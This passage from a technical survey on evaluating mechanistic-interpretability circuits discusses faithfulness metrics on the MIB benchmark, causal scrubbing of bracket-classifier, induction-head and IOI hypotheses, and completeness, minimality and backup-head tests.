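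*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) raises another problem with CMD. A method that correctly identifies a component with a strong negative effect will add it early, which lowers the circuit's score. Suppose four heads contribute −4, 3, 3 and 2 to a logit difference of 4. Adding them in order of strength gives faithfulness scores of −100%, −25%, 50% and 100%, which are on average 0.94 away from 1. Leaving the −4 until last gives 75%, 150%, 200% and 100%, with an average distance of 0.44. CMD therefore gives a better score to the order that ranks the strongest head last, although *MIB* intends it to reward finding any strong effect, including a negative one.

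### Results on the benchmark

*MIB* covers IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. EAP-IG did best on average on both measures. These are results for IOI in two of the models, including two entries from a 2025 competition that *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes:

| Search method | GPT-2 small: CMD | GPT-2 small: CPR | Qwen-2.5: CMD | Qwen-2.5: CPR |
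|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients on nodes | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 1.63 |
| Exact effect of each edge | 0.02 | 2.30 | 0.49 | 1.21 |
| Competition: better edge selection | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.01 | 1.71 |
| Competition: average of four methods | 0.03 | 2.43 | 0.02 | 1.88 |

Node circuits do badly because each node brings all its outgoing edges with it. The exact method's poor result in Qwen is more surprising. *MIB* suggests that the method may have been run on too few prompts, because it is slow, and that swapping edges one at a time doesn't show what happens when many change together.

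The two measures in this table can't describe the same circuits. CMD can never be smaller than the distance between CPR and 1, so a series of circuits with a CPR of 1.85 must have a CMD of at least 0.85, but the table lists 0.03. The benchmark probably selects edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. Selecting by signed score leaves out components that lower performance, which lets circuits outperform the full model. A method can therefore have an excellent CPR and an excellent CMD without any one circuit having both.

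The competition entries made useful but uneven gains. The edge-selection entry scored edges on repeated samples of the training prompts and dropped those whose effect kept changing sign. It had some of the best CMD results, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama its CMD was 0.45, worse than the 0.09 for plain EAP. The *Findings* conclude that no method clearly won.

CPR jumped much further in September 2026, when Arora, Acharya and colleagues' method, MAttr, averaged 5.6 on the leaderboard, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. MAttr learns a score for every edge. At each training step, it picks a circuit size at random, keeps the top-scoring edges up to that size, and mixes activity from another prompt into the rest. It then adjusts the scores to increase the logit difference. For IOI in GPT-2 small, its CPR on validation prompts was 10.59, which means that its circuits' logit difference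 in favor of the right name, averaged over circuit sizes, was about ten times the full model's.

This is an impressive result for a search that aims to raise performance, but such circuits don't behave like the model. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, attribute most of MAttr's CPR lead over their own method to overshoot. MAttr also did less well at small circuit sizes. Arora, Acharya and colleagues propose a compactness measure that gives these sizes more weight and counts how often the right answer beats the alternative. On IOI in GPT-2 small, MAttr scored 0.74 and EAP-IG 0.90. When they made small sizes more common in training, MAttr's compactness rose to 0.96 and its CPR was still 10.19.

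### When the search and the test use the same score

MAttr maximises the logit difference under the same ablation that the benchmark uses for grading. This is a sensible way to get a high score, but it makes the score weaker evidence about how the model works. A circuit can score well because it contains the parts the model uses, or because the search fitted it to this particular test.

Changing only the ablation used in the search can greatly change a circuit's score. *MIB* grades every circuit with resample ablation. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when the search also used resampling, but 0.29 when it used averages and 0.30 when it used optimal constants. *MIB* describes this result as expected, because the search that used resampling most resembles the test.

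*MIB* also includes a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit. For this model, it measures the probability that a ranking places a random edge from the true circuit above a random edge from outside it. Averages scored 0.78, optimal constants 0.77, and resampling 0.73. The differences are small and come from only one model, but the search that matched the test was no better at finding the correct edges, so much of its lead on CMD may come from the match.

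Reusing the same prompts to choose a circuit and report its score tends to make the score too high. Suppose a researcher compares 20 circuits that would all score 80% on an unlimited supply of prompts. On the prompts at hand, each score is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the best circuit will score about 89% on average. A researcher with an 85% threshold would accept it, but its score on new prompts would be about 80%. Circuits from a single ranking share many edges, so their errors are similar and the inflation is smaller.

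The same applies when the score determines where to cut the ranking. The study of arithmetic errors added edges until faithfulness reached 99–101%. Because that range was the stopping rule, the study's finding is the number of edges the circuit needed to reach it, not the percentage itself.

Held-out prompts fix the problem of fitting to particular prompts. *MIB* provides separate sets for finding circuits, adjusting the method and testing, and keeps one test set private. Its private IOI prompts use names and objects that don't appear in the public training or test prompts. But held-out sets can be too small to support firm conclusions, and the simple multiple-choice task has only 50 private questions. Every split also uses the same output measure and ablation, so held-out prompts can't show whether a circuit has been fitted to those choices.

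A researcher can test whether a circuit depends on the kind of substitute the search used by rerunning the unchanged circuit with a second ablation, for example with averages instead of resampling. The two percentages may differ, as the disputed edge in the Tracr model showed. But if the circuit does no better than a random one of the same size under the second ablation, its first score probably depended on something specific to the first ablation.

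A researcher can choose the circuit size on validation prompts and then run the held-out test once. The paper should report the size, the score, and the whole curve of score against size, so that readers can see whether a slightly smaller circuit would have failed.

### Finer units and smaller circuits

The choice of unit can change a score as much as the choice of search method. On *MIB*'s validation prompts, MAttr's average CPR was 2.06 for nodes and 6.59 for edges, because an edge circuit can drop a component's harmful connections. Researchers have also used units smaller than heads and MLPs, but each of these tests leaves part of the model's computation running or unexplained.

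In 2024, Marks and colleagues built sparse feature circuits, whose units come from sparse autoencoders. These are small networks trained to reconstruct a component's activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that these features are easier to interpret than neurons. The reconstruction is never exact, and the difference from the original activity is called the error term. Removing it can lower the circuit's score even if the features are right, but keeping it means that part of the score comes from activity that no feature describes. Marks and colleagues' usual test allows error terms into the circuit as nodes, so a node count may include some that nobody has interpreted. A paper should report those separately.

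Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, question whether such features are necessary for small circuits. They studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, ranking units on 300 pairs of prompts for each task and testing the circuits on 40 held-out pairs. Earlier comparisons had used MLP outputs, which mix the activity of many neurons. Using the neurons' activity before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better scoring method, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, which was comparable to the circuits made of features. Ablating those 200 neurons also removed nearly all the effect.

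Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons at each token position, so 200 is a tiny share. But the test replaces only the other MLP neurons with their averages and keeps all the attention heads running. A faithfulness of 0% corresponds to the model's score with every MLP neuron at its average. The result therefore shows that 200 neurons supply almost everything the MLPs contribute to this choice of verb beyond their average activity, not that they can do the task alone. The original IOI test did the reverse, ablating heads and leaving the MLPs running.

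The count is also very different when the circuit includes connections. Arora, Wu and colleagues searched for the important edges between the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, and their best method needed about 100,000 edges to pass 80% faithfulness. So the same behaviour can have a circuit of 200 parts or 100,000, depending on what the researcher counts and which connections the test cuts.

OpenAI's 2025 weight-sparse transformers are built with few connections, and their circuits are about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model at the same task loss. Matching the loss is fairer than comparing two percentages, because neither circuit can look smaller by doing the task less well. The test uses mean ablation, so the average activations that replace the removed parts contribute to the result without counting towards the circuit's size. The smaller circuits also come from models built to have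 them, so they don't show that anyone could find equally small ones in an ordinary model.

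## Testing what each part computes with causal scrubbing

A circuit's faithfulness percentage doesn't test whether its parts compute what their labels say, however small the circuit is. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues note that ablations are suited to testing claims about which components matter, but not claims about what information each one processes. They developed causal scrubbing at Redwood Research in 2022 to test both kinds of claim together.

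If a part of the model carries only one piece of information, replacing its activity with its activity on another input that shares that information shouldn't change the model's output. Miller and colleagues give the example of a node that supposedly detects whether the input is even. Its activity on one even input should be interchangeable with its activity on another. An ordinary circuit test doesn't check this, because it leaves everything inside the circuit unchanged. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that causal scrubbing intervenes on every connection in the network, both inside and outside the circuit.

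### The algorithm step by step

*Causal scrubbing* sets out the procedure in prose and in code. In outline, the researcher has to:

1. Write the hypothesis as a graph. Each node is a simple feature of the input, such as "this string has as many opening as closing brackets", and each edge shows one feature feeding into another.
2. Match every node of this graph to a part of the model, and every edge to a connection between the matching parts. Whatever has no match is unimportant under the hypothesis.
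3. Split the model into separate paths. A head normally computes one output that many later components share. After the split, each path from input to output has its own copy of the components along it, and its own input.
4. Pick a reference input at random and start from the output. For each matched part that feeds into it, pick a random input on which that part's feature has the same value as on the reference. For all the unmatched parts together, pick any input.
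5. Move one step back and do the same again. The new inputs have to match the input from the previous step, not the original reference.
6. Run the split model on all these inputs at once, and calculate the loss against the right answer for the reference input.
7. Repeat for many reference inputs, average the losses, and compare the result with the model's ordinary loss.

If the hypothesis is right, the two losses should be about equal despite these swaps. The procedure makes as many of the permitted swaps as it can in every run, so it gives one score for the whole explanation.

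Researchers may rewrite the model before they match it to the hypothesis, as long as it gives the same output on every input. For example, they can write a head's output as a predicted value plus a remainder, match only the predicted value, and take the remainder from any input. This lets them test quite detailed claims, but the procedure takes a lot of computing time because it follows every path separately.

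### One string through the bracket classifier

Redwood's bracket classifier is a three-layer transformer with two heads in each layer. Head 2.1 is the second head in the last layer, since both numbers count from 0. From earlier work, the researchers believed that the model relies on two tests:

- the count test: the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones
- the depth test: reading from right to left, the opening brackets never outnumber the closing ones.

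A string is balanced if it passes both the count test and the depth test. The first hypothesis was that heads 1.0 and 2.0 pass the result of the count test to the output, head 2.1 passes the result of the depth test, and nothing else feeding directly into the output matters.

Take "())(" as the reference string. It has two brackets of each kind, so it passes the count test. It fails the depth test at once, because the first bracket from the right is an opening one. The right answer is therefore "unbalanced". One possible set of random strings is:

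| Part of the model | What its string must share with "())(" | String |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1.0 | Passes the count test | "(())" |
| Head 2.0 | Passes the count test | ")()(" |
| Head 2.1 | Fails the depth test | "((()" |
| Everything else | Nothing | "))))" |

Each head's branch runs on its own string from the first layer onward, so head 2.0 receives what the earlier layers compute for ")()(". The reference string only supplies the correct answer and is never run through the model. If the hypothesis is correct, heads 1.0 and 2.0 signal a pass, head 2.1 signals a failure, and the model outputs "unbalanced" with a loss close to zero.

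Across 2,000 runs like this, the hypothesis recovered 88% of the loss, on the scale where shuffled labels score zero. The average loss was 0.25 when the reference string was unbalanced and 1.31 when it was balanced, so the scrubbed model predicted "unbalanced" too strongly.

The string ")()(" shows why. It passes the count test but can't be balanced, because it starts with a closing bracket. Head 2.0 signals "unbalanced" for all such strings, so when the reference is balanced, drawing one of them for head 2.0 pushes the model towards the wrong answer. The researchers changed the feature for heads 1.0 and 2.0 to "passes the count test and starts with an opening bracket". The loss fell to 0.65 on balanced strings and 0.18 on unbalanced ones, and the overall score rose to 93%.

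They admit that they could not have known from the 88% alone that anything was missing. They had plotted head 2.0's output for many strings and seen that it didn't follow the count test.

### Why vague hypotheses score higher

Suppose a hypothesis is a graph with a single node, "is the string balanced?", matched to the whole model. Causal scrubbing can then only replace the model's output for one string with its output for another string that has the same correct answer. The average loss doesn't change, so this hypothesis scores 100% even though it doesn't explain how the model works.

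Redwood's researchers added detail to the 93% version in two places, first separately and then together:

| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| The model's output shows whether the string is balanced | 100% |
| Three heads, with the opening-bracket check | 93% |
| The same, plus where heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information | 88% |
| The same as the 93% version, plus how head 2.1's test works at each position | 84% |
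| Both additions | 72% |

Every detail added to the hypothesis permits more swaps, and each swap can disturb the output. The 72% version combines up to 51 different strings in one run, 42 of them for head 2.1. That head is especially easy to disturb because it responds to a failure at any position, so one misleading string can make the model answer "unbalanced".

The detailed hypothesis, which includes everything in the 93% version and much more, is therefore not worse for scoring only 72%. The lower score shows that some of the extra detail is wrong or incomplete, which a researcher who stopped at 93% would have missed.

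Scores are comparable only between hypotheses that are equally specific. The 88% and 93% scores can be compared because both hypotheses name the same three heads and differ in only one feature. The scores for two accounts of head 2.1's position-by-position test can also be compared. A simple account recovered 77%, and one that allowed for an earlier head's attention to the wrong side of each position recovered 84%. Redwood's researchers had not worked out how to reward specificity in the score itself, though they suggested something like a limit on how much information a hypothesis may hold fixed.

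When shuffled labels set the zero point of the score, even a fair comparison can make a component with a real role look less important than it is. In the version that traces the information behind heads 1.0 and 2.0, head 0.0 supplies the count of brackets. Replacing its output there with its output on a random string lowered the score only from 88% to 84%.

### Induction heads, one claim at a time and together

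The same researchers tested induction heads in a two-layer language model with eight heads per layer and no MLPs. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley" twice, and the model splits it into "D", "urs" and "ley". At the second "urs", an induction head attends to the earlier "ley" and copies it to the output as the predicted next token.

The model's ordinary loss was 0.160 on web text, measured after tokens where this kind of copying tends to help. Running its two induction heads on unrelated text raised the loss to 0.213, which leaves a gap of 0.053 to explain. On this scale, 0% means that the induction heads contribute nothing specific to the text. This zero point is much closer to the full model's loss than one set by shuffling labels would be.

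According to the standard account of how these heads work:

- The query, which determines what the head searches for, comes from the current token ("urs").
- The keys, which the query is compared with, come from a first-layer head that copies each token's identity to the next position, so that "ley" carries a record of "urs".
- The values, which the head copies, come from the tokens themselves ("ley").

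The researchers tested each claim by itself, letting the other two inputs run normally, and then tested all three at once. The claim about queries recovered 51% of the gap, the claim about keys 79%, and the claim about values 90%. Together they recovered 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. The researchers also described the experiment to some of the people who wrote the original paper on induction heads, and those people guessed the result roughly correctly.

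| Version | Queries | Keys | Values | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| All first-layer heads contribute, with attention weights from unrelated text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys also draw on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads run normally for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Three of those heads, for queries only, act as if they always attend to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

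In every row, the joint score is within two points of the product of the other three. For the standard account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36. Errors in the three claims seem to compound, so testing each claim separately can make an explanation look much better than it is as a whole.

The last two rows show the same tradeoff between score and detail as the bracket experiments. To reach 91%, the researchers let four heads run exactly as in the real model, with no account of what they do. They were happy with the score but not with the hypothesis. Three of the four heads mostly attend to copies of the current token anywhere in the text, and copying from another "urs" gives the same result as copying from the current one. The final version therefore treats these three heads as if they attended only to the current token when they help form the queries, and returns to the stricter treatment of the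 keys. These changes lowered the score to 86% but left much less of the first layer unexplained.

None of these hypotheses assigns features to the heads. Each graph is the model with some connections missing, so a score of 86% supports an account of where the induction heads get their information, but not what that information means.

### The IOI circuit at 50% and 22%

Variengien tested the IOI circuit in much the same way. Paths in the circuit received the real prompt, and every other path received a prompt from the same template with different names. The first version let information pass through any MLP along the circuit's paths, because the original work had treated the MLPs as black boxes. The circuit kept 50% of the model's logit difference, compared with the published figure of 87%. When Variengien used a more specific version, which restricted most of the connections inside the circuit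 to direct ones between heads, the score fell to 22%.

The scores vary widely from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points around the 50% average and 64 around the 22% average. With 100 prompts, the averages are accurate to within roughly 12 points. But if the scores follow a bell curve, the circuit would favour the wrong name on about a fifth of the prompts in the looser version and a third in the stricter one. Variengien did not know why the scores vary but suspected that different names trigger different structures in the model.

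Variengien gives two reasons for the drop from 87%. Resampling does more damage than mean ablation on this task. Causal scrubbing also selects whole paths instead of nodes, so it cuts routes that the original test left open, such as the direct one from the Induction Heads to the Name Movers.

Miller and colleagues' work makes the point about paths harder to assess, because the circuit's score rose when they cut the connections missing from its diagram. Their result doesn't directly contradict Variengien's, since they replaced single edges with averages while Variengien resampled entire paths. But the two results suggest that cutting extra routes isn't enough to explain the drop, and that much of it comes from resampling or from how resampling and cutting combine.

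Variengien concluded that the explanation was not as good as the 87% had suggested, but that the new scores were not low enough to cast strong doubt on the paper's claims. This seems fair for the claim that these heads matter. But as with the induction heads, the test covered only the routes information takes, so neither the 50% nor the 22% is evidence about whether the heads' labels are right.

### False hypotheses that pass

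A low score means something in the hypothesis is wrong or missing. A high score is weaker evidence that the hypothesis is right, because several kinds of false hypothesis can also score highly.

Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, built small programs and tested false hypotheses about them. One program adds up a list of numbers whose last entry is always 1 or −1, but returns a total that is 2 too high. Its error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that the program ignores the last number, so causal scrubbing may replace that number freely:

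| Last number after the swap | Share of runs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 50% | 2 |
| −1 instead of 1 | 25% | 0 |
| 1 instead of −1 | 25% | 4 |
| Average | | 2 |

The average error is unchanged, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. This kind of cancellation can happen only if the model makes mistakes, because a swap can't improve an answer that was already right. The bracket classifier has an ordinary loss of 0.0003, so almost no cancellation is possible there.

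Errors can also cancel inside the model. Suppose two components each add an error of 1 or −1, always equal. Their sum is 2 or −2, and the average squared error is 4. If scrubbing takes the components' activity from two separate inputs, the errors cancel half the time and the average squared error falls to 2. Redwood's researchers saw something similar when they added detail to the 77% account of head 2.1. The score rose to 84% instead of falling, and they concluded that the gain did not indicate a better explanation.

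A hypothesis can even introduce information about the right answer that the model doesn't have. Redwood's researchers imagined a guessing game with easy and hard rounds, in which a player is asked for a bit that is practically impossible to work out. A correct guess earns 2 points in an easy round and 10 in a hard one, and a wrong guess loses 1 or 20. A sensible model guesses in easy rounds, answers "I don't know" in hard ones, and averages 0.25 points a round. If the hypothesis is that the model can work out the answer in hard rounds, scrubbing replaces half the hard rounds with easy ones in which the model's guess happens to match the right answer. This raises the model's average to about 2.6 points, although the hypothesis is false.

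Vagueness causes a different problem. If a researcher matches one node, "sorts the list", to a large part of a model, the hypothesis passes no matter which sorting method the model uses. Breaking the node into the steps of one particular method would usually expose a mistake about the method, but not always, because causal scrubbing checks only which inputs produce the same value in a part, not what that value is. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) discusses an example from Scheurer and colleagues' work in which part of a model computes 1/x but the hypothesis describes it as computing x. Any two inputs with the same x also have the same 1/x, so the swaps change nothing and the score is perfect.

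The same limit applies to features that are correlated in the data. Two features that always have the same value on the test inputs permit the same swaps, so they get the same score. If they nearly always agree, a hypothesis that names the wrong one scores only slightly lower. This is why the plain count test reached 88% even though heads 1.0 and 2.0 were also checking the opening bracket.

The data also limit what the test can check. A swap requires another input with exactly the same value of the feature. If the feature is a particular set of names at particular positions in a web page, there may be no second example, so the hypothesis can't be tested. Continuous features cause a similar problem, because the standard algorithm doesn't swap inputs whose values are merely close. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes a related case with pairs of prompts about a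 variable in a computer program. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping activity within pairs never disturbs the part of the model that copies the name, and a researcher could leave that part out without noticing.

### What the replies fix

In response to Scheurer and colleagues, a Redwood researcher regretted having presented causal scrubbing as a test of hypotheses. On this view, the method derives a strong prediction from a hypothesis, which researchers can then compare with the model's behavior. Passing proves little because false hypotheses can make true predictions, but a failed prediction indicates a problem with the hypothesis.

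Another early reader had worried that the method is too strict about what counts as a real circuit. The Redwood researcher answered that it is hard to see how a true claim about a model's structure could fail the test. That is right if "true" means exactly true, but hardly anyone believes that a circuit diagram is exactly true. Redwood's own researchers accept hypotheses that fall short of 100%, which they call an inconsistency in their approach.

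To address the cancellation problem, Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at each input's loss separately. In the adding program, the average change in error per input is 1, not 0, which would reveal that the hypothesis is false. A researcher could also look for the most damaging set of swaps that the hypothesis permits, instead of choosing swaps at random. In the adding program, this means always choosing the swap that raises the error to 4. Scheurer and colleagues agree that this would expose the false hypotheses in their examples, but they expect the worst case to be a less smooth measure and to give less information about how wrong a hypothesis is.

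Comparing the scrubbed model's outputs directly with the original's would catch cancellation too. A commenter responded to Redwood's objection about noise by saying that a component with no net effect on the test inputs may matter on others. For example, a leftover memorised rule might be harmless on the test inputs but ruin the model's performance on new ones. Both measures are therefore worth reporting when the purpose is to predict how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs.

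None of these remedies helps with vague hypotheses or perfectly correlated features. A vague hypothesis needs more detail, and correlated features need test inputs that separate them, such as strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but begin with a closing bracket.

### Use since 2022

Few researchers have adopted the full algorithm. In a later comment on *Causal scrubbing*, co-author Buck Shlegeris said this was because the method was moderately annoying to implement, because it made explanations look bad (Shlegeris thought the explanations were in fact bad), and because people in the field lacked interest in checking whether explanations are faithful. A reply pointed to several uses on very small models, including one in which an explanation of how a network does modular arithmetic held up quite well.

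Most published uses of causal scrubbing are partial. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) tests the claim that 11 channels in a network that steers a mouse through a maze track the position of the cheese. It replaces the channels' activity with activity from another maze, either one with the cheese in the same place or a random one. If the channels track the cheese, the same-place swaps should change the network's moves less than the random swaps do. This comparison doesn't require a perfect score, and the random swaps serve as a control.

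*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studies a six-layer transformer that finds paths through trees. It proposes that the model starts at the goal and climbs one step per layer, so that the head in the fourth layer outputs the node three steps above the goal. To test each head, Brinkmann and colleagues swapped its output between trees that have the same node at the position the head is supposed to output. For paths of up to five steps, this recovered close to 100% of the performance. On longer paths, the explanation still worked for the first four layers, but swaps in the last two made the model give wrong answers with high confidence. An average over all path lengths would have obscured where the explanation stops applying. Because they scrubbed one head at a time, the test doesn't show whether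 small errors would compound.

The full causal scrubbing standard is hard to meet. OpenAI's paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* splits it into two conditions: values of a node that supposedly mean the same thing must be interchangeable, and an irrelevant node must be able to take any value from its normal range without affecting the result. The researchers checked the first condition by forcing each node in a circuit to take only one of two values. This often worked, but it failed for some nodes, such as one that distinguishes three depths of nested lists. In early experiments, the second condition alone was much harder to meet than mean ablation. The weight-sparse models were designed to have small, readable circuits, so an ordinary language model is unlikely to do better.

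Parts of causal scrubbing have become more widely used than the full method. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits causal scrubbing with making resample ablation a common alternative to mean ablation. Miller and colleagues describe a simplified version from 2023 that doesn't require an explanation for each node, which makes it easier to use but means it doesn't check what the nodes compute.

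*Understanding AI from the Inside* names causal scrubbing as one of two popular ways to validate a circuit. The other is the interchange intervention, in which a researcher inserts activity from an input where a feature has a different value and checks that the answer changes as predicted. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses this second method to test Wang and colleagues' claim about what information the S-Inhibition Heads carry in the IOI task. In the unmodified model, the swap flipped the answer as predicted in 64.5% of pairs. In a model with extra training to concentrate the behaviour in a smaller circuit, it did so in 93%. The rate was only 3% for a random set of connections of the same size and 0% for a deliberately false hypothesis. Unlike the 87%, 50% and 22%, these figures are direct evidence about whether a label is right. They support the label for these heads, though about a third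 of the pairs in the unmodified model didn't behave as predicted.

Researchers have also begun to hand such checks to AI systems. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), language-model agents propose a role for a component and then design an experiment to test it. Interchange interventions are one of the suggested methods. If the evidence contradicts the proposed role, the agents propose another. This could make testing labels much less work, but the agents examine one component at a time, so they could miss errors that compound across components, as they did for the induction heads.

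## Checking for missing, redundant and unnecessary parts

Suppose a model contains two identical circuits that run in parallel, and either one is enough to produce the right answer. A researcher who finds one and ablates everything else will measure a faithfulness of 100% despite having found only half of the mechanism. Testing the labels wouldn't reveal the missing circuit, because every part of the circuit that was found may be labeled correctly.

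Wang and colleagues use this example to introduce two further criteria. Completeness requires the circuit to contain every part the model uses for the task, and minimality requires it to contain no others.

### Completeness and minimality

M is the model, C is the circuit and F is the average score. M \ K and C \ K are the model and the circuit after the researcher has also ablated a set of parts K.

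- Completeness: for every set K of parts of C, the mismatch |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small.
- Minimality: for every part v of C, there is a set K of other parts of C for which |F(C \ K) − F(C \ (K ∪ {v}))| is large.

A complete circuit therefore responds to damage in the same way as the model. In the example, suppose the score is 4 if at least one of the two circuits, C1 and C2, is working, and 0 if neither is. A researcher who has found only C1 gets these results:

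| Parts removed (K) | Score of circuit C1 | Score of model | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| All of C1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The second row shows that C1 is incomplete. The combination of C1 and C2 passes because C2 still runs when C1 is removed, just as it does in the model.

The combination is also minimal. Removing one part of C1 changes nothing while C2 is present, because C2 does the same job, so the definition lets the researcher remove other parts first. Removing C2 first (K = C2) leaves only C1. If C1 works only with all its parts, removing any one of them then lowers the score from 4 to 0.

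Completeness includes two simpler tests as special cases. If K is empty, the mismatch is the ordinary faithfulness gap. If K is the whole circuit, completeness becomes a removal test, which compares the model without the circuit to the model with everything ablated.

Niels and Iván critique these criteria, showing that the formulas don't always match what the words mean. An unfaithful circuit always counts as incomplete, even if its only fault is an extra part that lowers the score, so removing that part can make the circuit "complete". Minimality tests can also miss unnecessary parts that cancel each other. In one example, node A does the whole task, and two other nodes always add 1 and −1 to its output. Removing any one of the three makes the answer wrong, so all three look necessary, but A works without the other two. Testing groups of parts as well as single ones would catch this.

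### Backup heads in the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues found redundancy while searching for the IOI circuit. When they knocked out all three Name Mover Heads, which copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail. Other heads had taken over the copying, and the Negative Name Movers had become less negative, with one contributing positively. This kind of compensation is called self-repair, or the Hydra effect.

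The published circuit includes eight Backup Name Movers. These are the heads outside its other classes whose direct effect passed a 2% threshold after the knockout. Wang and colleagues call this choice arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary Name Movers, and the other four have different attention patterns. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 small learned to compensate because its training used dropout, but they didn't test this.

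A full check of completeness would require testing every subset of the circuit. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, even if only whole heads are counted, so they sampled subsets in three ways. Ten random subsets gave small mismatches, and so did removing one class of head at a time. For the third method, they built up subsets one head at a time, looking for large effects, and found a mismatch of up to 3.09 logits. That is 87% of the model's original score, which matches the 87% for faithfulness only by coincidence.

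This is strong evidence that the circuit is incomplete. The two runs behind each mismatch differ only in whether the attention heads outside the circuit run normally or have their outputs averaged, so those heads must account for the 3.09. Their function is less clear. The subsets the search found mix several classes of head, such as two Name Movers, two Induction Heads and a Previous Token Head, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret them.

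The circuit did better on minimality. For every head, there is a set K of other heads such that, once K is removed, removing the head as well changes the score by at least 1% of the model's logit difference. But two of the backup heads change the score by only 0.04, from 0.45 to 0.41, and only after most of the other name-moving heads are removed. The formula also ignores the direction of the change. With the other two Name Movers already removed, removing the third raises the score from 1.91 to 2.11, and this increase counts as evidence that the head belongs in the circuit.

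### The cruder circuit

A circuit can score high on faithfulness and still be incomplete. The cruder 13-head circuit has no backup heads, yet its faithfulness is 97%. That figure treats the 0.1 that Wang and colleagues report as a difference in logits, which matches their definition. If they meant a tenth of the model's score, the figure would be 90%, which is still higher than the full circuit's.

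When Wang and colleagues removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, the model scored much higher than the cruder circuit, which showed that the cruder circuit was incomplete. The 26-head circuit passed those tests, but the search that removed heads one at a time found similarly large mismatches between the model and both circuits. The evidence therefore shows that the 26-head circuit matches the model better under random and whole-class removals, but it doesn't show that the circuit is complete.

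Whether a circuit should include its backups depends partly on what the circuit is for. Niels and Iván note that completeness requires including them, and that this requirement is debatable. A researcher who wants to describe how GPT-2 small normally picks "Mary" could reasonably leave out heads that hardly contribute until others fail, but one who wants to disable the behaviour needs to include them.

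### Removing the circuit

A removal test ablates the circuit instead of its complement. In the two-circuit example, a single run is enough to detect the missing half, because the model still scores 4 after C1 is ablated.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) ran both kinds of test on a five-layer model trained on children's stories. Each of its MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, of which only eight can be active at each position, and most of the neurons respond to something a person can recognise. For each prompt, they used a search that added neurons to a circuit one at a time. They then divided the probability of the model's predicted word by its original value, first with only the circuit's neurons running and then with only those neurons set to zero. They call the second ratio completeness, but it is a removal score, so lower is better.

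| Predicted word | Neurons in circuit | Probability kept with circuit alone | Probability kept without circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "eat" | 11 | 96% | 20% |
| "read" | 10 | 96% | 60% |
| "mirror" | 3 | 96% | 91% |
| "mirror" | 20 | 100% | 63% |

The "mirror" prompt is nearly a real case of the two-circuit example. Three neurons are enough to reproduce the prediction, but removing them barely affects it. In a control on the "eat" prompt, removing 11 random neurons left 99.8% of the probability.

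Faithfulness saturates before completeness on some prompts but not most, contrary to what Korznikov and colleagues conclude. With thresholds of 95% for the circuit alone and 20% for the model without it, 6 of the 16 prompts reached the faithfulness threshold first, 9 reached the removal threshold first, and one reached both at the same circuit size. The thresholds are arbitrary, so the order doesn't mean much, but neither score can replace the other.

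A collapse in the score after a circuit is removed is also easy to misread. Shi and colleagues found that removing the IOI circuit changed GPT-2 small's score more than removing the entire model did. This happened when they replaced the removed activity with activity from an altered prompt, but not when they replaced it with zeros. Removing everything reproduces the run on the altered prompt, whereas removing only the circuit mixes activity from two prompts, which may push the model towards a wrong answer. They conclude that removal alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

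### Searching for parts that cover for each other

Backups also cause search algorithms that test one part at a time to underrate the main heads. In *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026), Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing the regular Name Movers in GPT-2 small had an effect of only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups. When they held later components at their normal values, so that those components could not compensate, the effect of the regular Name Movers rose to 1.16 and that of the backups fell to 0.60.

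Their search method, JuntaLearner, removes sets of heads instead of single ones. It scores every head, draws sets in which high-scoring heads are more likely to appear, measures how much damage removing each set does, and adjusts the scores. The sets shrink during training, in GPT-2 small from 20 heads to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1. Large sets can include a head along with its backup, and small ones help separate the heads that matter from those that happened to be drawn with them.

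They grade circuits with two new measures:

- kill = (F(M) − F(M \ C)) / (F(M) − F(everything ablated))
- net = kill on the circuit's own task, capped at 1, minus the average kill on other tasks

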